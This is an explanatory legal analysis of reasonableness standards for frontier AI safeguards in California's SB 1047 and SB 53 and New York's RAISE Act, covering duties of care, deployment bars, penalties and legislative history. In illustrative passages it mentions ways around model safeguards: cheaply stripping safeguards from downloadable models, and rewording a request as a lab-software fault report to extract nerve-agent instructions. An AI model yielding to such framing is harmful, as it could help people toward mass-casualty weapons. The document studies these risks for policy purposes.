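# Reasonableness standards for frontier AI safeguards in US state law

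## The laws and the legal terms they rely on

Since 2024, legislators in California and New York have written a series of bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The bills cover a narrow class of outcomes that would cause dozens of deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking a power grid with no person directing it. Some texts required the companies that build these models to guard against such outcomes, and used the word "reasonable" to define how much protection was enough. Others required companies to publish a safety plan and follow it.

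### Frontier models and their safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Training is the process of adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, also placed duties on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

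SB 1047 and New York's first text added a cost test, which required the computing used for training to be worth more than $100 million. Legislators dropped that test in the later texts and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register with New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a hospital or bank does not become a developer just by buying an AI application.

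A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from such a model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as one for help making a pathogen spread more easily. An output filter is a second program that reads the model's draft reply and blocks it if it contains, for example, a recipe for a nerve agent. Access limits restrict who may use what. A company might offer its model's strongest hacking abilities only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Monitoring tracks use over time and can catch a customer who splits one dangerous question into forty that look harmless. Weight security protects the file of weights, for example by encrypting it and letting only a few employees copy it. A developer can also delay the release of a finished model until outside testers have tried to misuse it.

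These measures depend on one another. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. SB 1047 would have required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Safeguards also cost money and can block legitimate users. A filter strict enough to stop a poisoner will also stop some toxicologists, so the legal question is whether the protection is sufficient, not whether it is the strongest possible.

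### The texts and their dates

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both chambers in California at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). He then convened a working group, and Wiener drew on its June 2025 report for a narrower bill, SB 53. MultiState (2025) reported that Newsom signed SB 53, and Wikipedia's article on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* dates the signing to September 2025.

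Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart. Both chambers passed the first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to change it. New York regularly makes such changes through a chapter amendment, a second bill that alters a newly signed law on terms the governor and the legislature settle at signing. Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", the reason for the changes quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

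Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the amendment's introduction to 6 January 2026, its passage in the second chamber to 11 March, and Hochul's signature to 27 March. The table lists these dates alongside the most important difference for this section, which is whether an attorney general enforcing the text could challenge the safeguard itself or only what the developer disclosed and whether it kept its promises.

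| Date | Event | What an attorney general could challenge under the text |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 | The safeguard itself, as well as the written plan |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Nothing; the bill did not become law |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | The safeguard itself, as well as the written plan |
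| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Only disclosure and promise-keeping |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with amendments agreed | The safeguard itself, until the amendments replace the text |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment, in force 1 January 2027 | Only disclosure and promise-keeping |

Under the December text, New York's act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counted from 19 December, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that moved the start to 2027. Read literally, the original duties may have been in force for about a week. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers, a third state, Illinois, has a bill with similar duties and an independent audit requirement, SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

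Under a promise-keeping test, an attorney general compares what a company published with what its staff did. If the plan covers the topics on the legislature's list and the company follows it, the statute gives the attorney general no separate ground for arguing that a better plan was available. The Assembly committee wrote in its analysis of a later draft of SB 53 that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk" for the danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed used "critical harm", with different thresholds.

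### Negligence and the attorney general's civil action

American lawyers encounter the word "reasonable" most often in negligence law, which requires people who carelessly injure others to pay for the harm. Judges developed most of this law case by case, though some states have put its core into a statute. For example, Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

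A negligence claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Suppose a delivery company's van hits a cyclist. The company owed the cyclist a duty of care, because anyone who puts a vehicle on the road owes one to other road users. It breached that duty by skipping brake inspections that a careful operator would have done. The missed inspections must also have caused the collision, which they did not if the cyclist swerved out so late that perfect brakes would have made no difference. Even if they did cause it, the injury must be of a kind that made skipping them careless in the first place. Finally, the cyclist must have suffered harm, such as a broken leg; a near miss is not enough, even if the brakes were very bad.

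The word "reasonable" matters mainly in the second element, breach. The court compares what the company did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, a standard lawyers call reasonable care. Because this is a test of conduct, a company that inspected its brakes faithfully passes it even if a freak failure causes its van to hit a cyclist. Some of the AI texts also use the phrase "unreasonable risk", which concerns the danger that remains despite such care. Under that test, the question would be whether a van with those brakes should be on the road, given how much danger it poses, what better brakes would cost and what the deliveries are worth. A developer could work diligently and still have a model that is too dangerous to release.

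All four texts in the table assign enforcement to the state attorney general, not to injured people. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and is elected in both California and New York. In a civil action, the attorney general sues on the public's behalf for money or a court order. The action cannot lead to prison, and the state usually has to show only that the violation more likely than not took place, which is a lighter burden of proof than in a criminal case. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a unit that Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November 2026, whose tasks include enforcing the RAISE Act.

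Maximum penalties have fallen over time. SB 1047 set them at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that means $10 million and $30 million, which New York's legislators then adopted as fixed caps in the RAISE Act. The chapter amendment cut those caps to $1 million and $3 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

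A suit of this kind need not follow the four elements, because the attorney general has to prove only what the statute requires. Under the RAISE Act as passed, James could have sued over a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm before anyone was hurt, without showing that a missing safeguard had caused an actual injury. SB 1047 did not go quite as far, because it tied the percentage penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although the attorney general could seek a court order without either. When a plaintiff has to prove less about consequences, more of the case depends on the meaning of "reasonable".

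Both versions of New York's RAISE Act rule out private suits for violations. But the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also provides that its duties add to those under other law and take away no existing rights. Someone could therefore still bring a negligence claim if a frontier model contributed to their injury, and would have to prove all four elements, including a failure of reasonable care. So a court may one day have to decide whether a safeguard was good enough, even in a state whose AI statute covers only disclosure.

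### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, while "drive with care" is a standard. The legislature sets the speed limit in advance, so a police officer only has to measure a driver's speed. What counts as driving with care on a particular foggy road isn't decided until someone has to judge a particular driver, usually after a crash.

Courts can move this boundary. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, tried to turn care at railway crossings into something close to a rule by requiring a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was near to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the same court that this precaution is often useless, since the train may arrive while the driver is walking back to his truck. Holmes had fixed what care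 required too early, on the basis of too few crossings, and the Court returned the question to the jury.

All the AI texts contain rules, such as the 10^26 threshold and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident (California allows 15 days under SB 53). But SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used standards for the central matter of how well a developer must guard its model. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes blurred this distinction by comparing AI safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. A seatbelt is a known device, and federal regulators have specified how strong it must be. No regulator had specified the "appropriate safeguards" that the RAISE Act called for as passed.

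Legislators had a fair reason to leave the matter open. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that measures adopted on thin evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late. Legislators who don't know which filter works can still require a reasonable one, and the requirement will tighten as filters improve. Specific rules, by comparison, have to be updated. SB 1047's drafters expected its computing threshold to go out of date and told a state agency to revise it every year from 2027. Newsom's complaint that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself" is therefore a stronger objection to the threshold than to the duty of care.

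A reasonableness standard creates uncertainty, first for the developer, which must choose its safeguards before release. A court would judge them later, perhaps after a disaster that makes every omission look obvious. Hochul's objection about specificity concerns this uncertainty, as does the argument in the Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill as passed gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counts as an unreasonable risk. The worry about discretion is partly right, because an attorney general chooses whom to investigate and on what terms to settle, and a company that settles never gets a ruling. But under the first RAISE Act, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge and could not have decided the meaning of the phrase alone.

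If a legislature writes "reasonable" without defining it, others must decide what it requires. The developer does so first, provisionally, when it decides what to build and when to release it. An attorney general does so in deciding to sue, and a judge or jury then makes a decision that binds the parties. Appeal courts may later turn a series of verdicts into something closer to a rule, as Justice Holmes tried to do for drivers at railroad crossings. California's legislators listed a few factors to consider in SB 1047, including a comparison with the safety plans of rival developers, but New York's listed none for "unreasonable risk". For the rest, lawyers would have to borrow from negligence and product liability law, from older safety statutes that contain the same phrase, and from cases in which regulators have accused companies of failing to protect data with reasonable security.

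## The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047

In the enrolled version of SB 1047, the final text that both chambers passed and sent to the governor, the California Legislature used the word "reasonable" in five clauses of section 22603 to set how well a developer had to guard its model. Some of the clauses applied before training and some before release. All of them concerned critical harm, so the definition of that term limited the scope of the duty.

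### What counted as critical harm

The bill's definition of critical harm included creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that resulted in mass casualties, a term the bill did not define. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same thresholds applied to harm that a model did while acting with little human oversight, but only when the conduct would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had done it. A model that lost a pension fund $600 million through bad trades would probably have fallen outside the definition, because poor investment judgment is not a crime.

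Legislators added a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) called this provision vague and asked legislators to remove it, but they kept it. In every category, the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

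### The five clauses

| Clause | When it applied | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Before training | Put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification |
| (a)(3) | Before training | Adopt a safety and security protocol whose measures would satisfy the duty of reasonable care |
| (a)(8) | Before training | Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm |
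| (b)(3) | Before release, or use beyond training and testing | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm |
| (b)(4) | Before release, or use beyond training and testing | Take reasonable care to make the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, traceable to it |

In the cybersecurity clause, "reasonable" describes the protections, not the developer's effort. A developer that left the weights on a badly guarded server could not have defended itself by showing that its security team worked hard. Legislators also named attackers a developer had to plan for, including "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with great expertise and resources, such as a foreign intelligence service. Preparing only for ordinary criminals would therefore not have been enough. But the protections only had to be appropriate to the risk, so a developer did not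 have to be able to stop every intelligence service.

Clauses (a)(8) and (b)(3) overlap. Clause (a)(8) is broad enough to cover precautions missing from the developer's protocol, such as waiting for a better test before training a larger model. Clause (b)(3) covers the safeguards on a model that is about to go into use, and those safeguards are meant to prevent critical harm itself, not just an unreasonable risk of it. On a strict reading, (b)(3) is more demanding because it covers even small risks. The difference would seldom have mattered in court, since reasonable people do not take burdensome precautions against trivial risks.

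The more practical difference is that the cybersecurity duty covered only modified copies that the developer controlled, while (b)(3) covered "derivatives" without that limit, and so could reach models that anyone can download and alter. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading downloadable models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that released weights would have had to take that into account. The enrolled definition of a derivative mentions retrained copies only where the retraining cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it leaves out cheaper ones. This looks like a drafting slip, and it might not have helped developers much, because the protocol still had to address later modifications.

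The attribution duty in (b)(4) requires only reasonable care, and only "to the extent reasonably possible". A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs that connect an output to an account, but it may have no way to do this once other people run the weights on their own machines.

Other duties had no such qualification. A developer had to be able to shut down every copy under its control, and clause (a)(4) required it to carry out its protocol as written. If it promised weekly tests but ran them monthly, it broke that clause, even if a careful company would have thought monthly tests sufficient. An ambitious protocol therefore gave the attorney general more to enforce than a modest one, so developers had a reason to promise less. The main check on this incentive was the requirement in (a)(3) that the protocol's measures be good enough.

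### Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk

Under (a)(3)(A), the protocol had to specify protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court applying this requirement would have had to assess both how dangerous the model was and how carefully the developer had worked.

A developer could take reasonable care and still produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Suppose a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, and a simple trick with the wording of the request gets around its refusal training. The risk is unreasonable. The developer could still have shown reasonable care if it had hired biologists, tried every known trick and missed one that nobody had yet described, but not if it had never tested the refusals against tricks. Section 22603(c) would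 still have barred the careful developer from using or releasing the model, because it separately prohibited the use or release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

A developer that tests nothing and happens to produce a harmless model is a harder case, because it has not taken care even though there was no danger to find. Under the bill's wording, a court could have found a violation and ordered the tests, but could not have imposed a penalty without harm or an imminent threat.

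Under the protocol's testing procedure, a developer also had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or a modified copy, posed an unreasonable risk. The developer could therefore have used ignorance of a risk as a defense only if it had made a proper effort to find out.

### The evidence of care

Section 22606(b) listed four "relevant but not conclusive" considerations for courts deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care. Both the developer and the attorney general could have offered evidence on each, but the quality of the developer's protocol would not have decided the case by itself.

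The quality of the protocol would have been the easiest to examine. The developer would have had to keep the unredacted document, with a record of revisions, for as long as the model was available and five years afterwards, and the attorney general could have demanded it. An expert witness could then have assessed whether the planned measures suited the threat, for instance whether an output filter needed monitoring as a backup.

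Lawyers would have needed internal records to show whether the developer had faithfully followed its plan, including who approved the release, which tests ran, and whether someone switched off a filter because it slowed the product down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have reported on compliance every year. Employees could also have gone to the attorney general under the bill's whistleblower protections.

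Courts could also have considered whether, in "quality and implementation", a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of other developers of comparably powerful models. They could have judged quality from the published protocols, though these would have been redacted. Implementation would have been much harder to compare, because a developer defending itself would have had to prove how faithfully its competitors followed their own protocols, using records it had no ordinary right to see. The comparison would also have been lenient on every developer if the whole industry was careless. In a letter to Newsom dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that some companies had still not adopted such plans and that others had been vague about theirs.

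The last consideration was how rigorously and how well the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks. The evidence would have been test results, which the bill required in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and whatever managers wrote when a result worried them. The bill also required a senior officer to sign an annual statement to the attorney general assessing the risk that the protocol might be insufficient even if everyone followed it. A candid statement would have helped to show rigor, but after an accident it would also have shown that the company knew about the weakness.

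All four considerations concern how the developer planned and worked. Legislators did not mention the cost of a stronger safeguard, how many legitimate users it would have blocked or whether it would have prevented the harm. But the list was not exhaustive, and a court deciding what a reasonable person would have done could hardly have ignored these factors. The considerations applied only to "reasonable care", so by their terms they did not govern the "reasonable" protections in the cybersecurity clause.

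Section 22603(i) added that a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable bodies. It did not require the developer to follow them. A company that read a NIST recommendation on protecting model weights, rejected it and wrote down why would have complied with this clause, although a court might still have found the decision careless. A separate body of case law addresses how much weight industry custom carries in such a dispute.

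### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August. The March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes it, began with a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it had to adopt a range of safeguards and implement all the official and industry guidance that later versions only required it to consider.

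By June the bill's central phrase was "reasonable assurance". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the tests had to be sufficient to provide that assurance. Opponents said this amounted to proving a model safe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible", Brookings reports. However, the bill at the time stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

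Anthropic's July letter was the most influential request for a change, though the company asked for something different from what it got. Anthropic objected to the state judging the content of a protocol, including whether the tests gave "reasonable assurance", before any harm had occurred. Its own plan was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted each company to design and publish its own plan, and the state to enforce honesty about it. Under this proposal, if a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

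The Assembly's appropriations committee accepted amendments on 15 August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The drafters had therefore replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, which he described as the most common standard in tort law, the area of law that covers negligence and other civil wrongs. He credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Legislators adopted the company's idea of making the protocol's quality a factor, but they applied reasonable care to duties before training and release, whereas Anthropic had wanted a test that applied after a disaster. The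 company considered the result "halfway" between its own proposal and the original bill, and thought its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

The phrases lead to different results when the evidence is poor. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence. A developer might run every known test of whether its model could help to build a biological weapon and get mixed results. Under the June text, the developer would fall short because its tests were not sufficient to provide assurance, even though no one could have tested better. Under the August text, the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done next, which might have been to add access limits, delay the release, or go ahead. The wording on safeguards before release changed in the same direction, from implementing "reasonable safeguards" to taking reasonable care to implement appropriate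 ones.

On paper, the amendment weakened the bill. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" in *Guide to SB 1047*, and IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* likewise described the change as relaxing the language. Brookings expected less rigor in safety but more legal certainty, because reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it. It is less clear how much a prosecutor would have lost. Before the change, Weil (2024) had argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that the attorney general would find it extraordinarily difficult to prove a lack of reasonable assurance where no one had yet thought of a better safety measure. A standard that is stricter in theory may not deter much if violations can seldom be proved. The August changes to the remedies probably weakened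 the bill more than the new wording did.

### What a court could have ordered

Civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could be death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, and did not have to be a critical harm. If a developer's carelessness about safeguards had let an attacker use its model to wreck a pumping station, the state could have sought a penalty even if the loss was far below $500 million.

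The caps were 10 and 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, so a first violation on a $1 billion training run could have cost the developer up to $100 million. Earlier versions of the bill based the percentages on the full cost of developing the model, excluding labor. Weil questioned tying the caps to either cost, because an expensive model is not necessarily dangerous. The caps are also small compared with the harm that legislators wanted to prevent. For a first violation on a $100 million run, the cap would have been $10 million, or 2 percent of the $500 million damage threshold.

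Damages could have been far larger, since the attorney general could have sought both compensation for the harm and punitive damages. Punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness would not have been enough. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under it to customers in exchange for access to the model. It would have required courts to disregard a corporate structure if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to avoid liability and the structure would have frustrated recovery.

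An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, required neither harm nor an imminent threat. This reversed the spring and June versions, which, by the two committees' accounts, required harm or an imminent risk for preventive orders but not for penalties. Brookings overlooked injunctions when it wrote that the amended bill let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic warned Newsom that the power to enforce the entire bill through injunctions before any harm was "a vector for overreach".

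Existing California law limited the danger of overreach. As Calvin pointed out, it allows an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge of both the violation and the threat of such injury. The bill also provided for declaratory relief, in which a court rules on the parties' rights and duties without awarding money. Developers could have learned from such a ruling what reasonable care required of a particular safeguard before an accident tested it.

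### Restated law or new exposure

The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that developers already face liability under ordinary tort law if they fail to take reasonable care, and that the bill only made this clearer. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists this among the supporters' main arguments. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor interviewed for Gary Marcus's *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, broadly agreed, saying that the bill mostly clarified liability that probably already exists but is not widely known. Marcus added that companies will consider their actions more carefully if they realize sooner that they could be liable.

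Much of this is right for a suit brought after an injury. California's general duty of ordinary care has no exception for software companies, and thezvi expected that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would lose heavily under existing law too. Ordinary tort law is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, since it covers individual injuries, such as a broken leg, as well as disasters.

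The sponsors' claim is weakest when someone other than the developer uses the model to cause harm. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack, and accepted that courts would rightly not hold the laptop's manufacturer responsible. It argued that AI differs because a developer can train a model not to help, and that developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. A court might or might not accept that argument under existing law. SB 1047 would have settled the question in suits brought by the attorney general, which is why Anthropic described the bill as "strengthening and clarifying" tort law, and strengthening the law means changing it.

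The bill's approach to enforcement was newer still, because the attorney general could have gone to court before anyone was injured, while a person with a negligence claim has to wait for an injury. The bill would also have required developers to write and publish a safety plan, hire an annual auditor and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, none of which negligence law requires. These duties would have produced a large body of evidence, and nothing in the bill stopped injured people from using it in their own lawsuits. They might also have benefited from section 669 of California's Evidence Code, under which a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A developer that departed from its own protocol could have faced that presumption, even if the departure was sensible.

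Critics were therefore right that the bill created new exposure, though many of them blamed the standard of care for it. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* includes a complaint by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, about a "chillingly vague enforcement regime". He was writing about the spring version, which included a new state agency with broad powers and the threat of perjury charges. The August amendments removed both. Arvind Narayanan objected that no one can be certain a frontier model "cannot enable critical harm". That is true, but Accountable AI's *SB 1047* argues that the amended bill required only reasonable care, which has never meant certainty. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems with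 the underlying construct".

Weil had criticized the bill from the opposite side, arguing that a developer liable only for a lack of care has no reason to invest in safety beyond the precautions a plaintiff could prove it should have taken, which may be very little in a young field. He wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful, as companies that use explosives already do. His argument is good for harms a company can afford to pay for, but the threat of liability deters much less when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. For that reason, he also proposed compulsory insurance, as well as punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger.

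### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. A month later Newsom (2024) vetoed it, mainly because of the models it covered. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so.

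This was his strongest point. The Assembly's privacy committee had conceded in June that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power might one day cause a critical harm. Its answer was to let a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, and training gets cheaper. thezvi was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by then. The cost threshold would then have determined which models the bill covered, and a dangerous model that cost less to train would have been exempt until the legislature passed another law.

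Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duty of care partly addressed this objection, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. A company that used its model only to translate its own manuals would have needed fewer safeguards than one that sold access to millions of strangers. But the bill would still have required both to have audits, a shutdown capability and a written protocol. The setting is also a poor guide to some of a model's dangers, because someone who stole the weights of a translation tool could use them for anything the model can do.

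Governor Newsom disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve or thought that California had no role where national security was involved. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He did not object to reasonable care as a standard, the considerations for judging it or the size of the penalties, and he wrote that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

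## The bar on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk

On 12 June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom's veto, New York's legislators passed a frontier AI bill prohibiting developers from releasing or using a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill did not use the phrase "reasonable care". The amendments Hochul negotiated at signing removed the prohibition. Legislators had passed print B of the bill, S6953-B, which Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) dates to 9 June. New York reprints a bill under a new letter each time legislators amend it, and much of the published criticism concerns earlier prints. Those included annual outside audits and whistleblower protections, which legislators dropped before the vote, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) notes.

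### What New York prohibited

Section 1421(1)(e) of the New York State Senate's print B required a large developer to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. Section 1421(2) barred deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This bar mattered most when no available safeguard was good enough, because the developer then could not deploy the model, however much it had spent on filters.

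The bar also applied for longer than the safeguards clause, which developers had to satisfy before deployment. "Deploy" included using a model, so the bar continued to apply as long as anyone ran the model. A developer might release a model lawfully in March, learn in June that a researcher had found a way around its filters, and break the law by continuing to run it without a fix.

The RAISE Act defined deploying a model as using it or making it "foreseeably available" to someone else to use, modify or copy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* took this to mean giving outsiders access, but the definition also covers the developer's own use, whether or not outsiders have access. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, confirmed in spring 2025 that the bill covered most internal use. He said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*The RAISE Act*) that more of the risk was now coming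 from internal use.

The definition made exceptions for training or developing the model, for evaluating it or other frontier models, and for complying with the law. A company could therefore test a dangerous model in a closed laboratory. The definition was less clear on whether the company could use that model to help build a successor. The exception for evaluation covered "other frontier models" but the exception for training did not, which suggests that helping to build a successor counted as ordinary use.

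The bill applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. A smaller model also counted as a frontier model if a company had spent more than $5 million on computing to train it on a larger model's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. Bores wanted that provision so that the bill would cover companies that copy a frontier model's abilities cheaply.

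A harm counted as critical if it killed or seriously injured 100 people or more, or if the damage to money or property reached $1 billion. The developer's use, storage or release of the model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to come about through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The test for the model's conduct was much the same as in SB 1047.

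New York's definition had no separate category for cyberattacks and no catch-all for comparable harms. If a hacker had used a model's advice to cut off a city's power, at a cost of $2 billion, the definition would not have covered the loss. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill did not require developers to consider cyber risk, because "maybe that ship has sailed". His description is slightly too broad, since a model that carried out the same attack on its own would have been committing a crime and would have met the definition.

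The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, depending on its severity. A court could also have issued an injunction or a declaration, but the bill did not allow the compensation or punitive damages available under SB 1047. The Reason Foundation, which opposed the bill, misstated the likely fines as $5 million to $15 million and the casualty threshold as 100 million people.

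Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, argued that large companies would treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, while the same fine could destroy a smaller company. He is probably right about the large companies. But even the smallest company covered had already spent more than $100 million on computing, so a first fine could not have exceeded a tenth of that. An injunction would have threatened companies of either size more than a fine, because a company that has to withdraw its best model loses the income from it.

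### The same bar in California

The California Legislature included both a duty of care and a ban on dangerous models in SB 1047. The ban, in section 22603(c), was nearly identical to New York's.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment bar | No use or release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
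| Safeguards before release | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards | Implement appropriate safeguards |
| Guidance for courts | Four considerations, for reasonable care only | None |
| Information available elsewhere | Outside the definition of critical harm | No exclusion |
| Penalty without harm or an imminent threat | No | Yes |
| Damages | Yes | No |

Both bars covered a developer's own use of its model, and both exempted training, evaluation and legal compliance. New York had neither California's wording on care nor any list of factors for judging it. California's four factors did not apply to its bar, so a judge deciding whether a risk was unreasonable under section 22603(c) would have had no more guidance than a judge in New York.

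The missing words affected the safeguards clause more. In California, a developer whose filter failed could have defended itself by proving that it had chosen and built the filter carefully. In New York, it would have had to argue that the filter was "appropriate" even though it failed. A court might have accepted that argument, since a sensible precaution can fail, but the bill contained no explicit defense of diligence.

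### Careful developers and lucky ones

Suppose a developer hires chemists who spend four months trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a new model. They fail, and the developer releases the model. Three weeks later, a graduate student finds that it will supply the instructions if the request looks like a fault report for laboratory software. As with SB 1047's bar, the developer's care may not be enough. On a strict reading, the testing is no defense, though it might persuade a judge to set a lower penalty.

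A developer that cuts its testing to two days to meet a launch date is careless. But it does not violate the bar if its model turns out to be poor at chemistry and every other skill that could lead to critical harm, because such a model poses no unreasonable risk.

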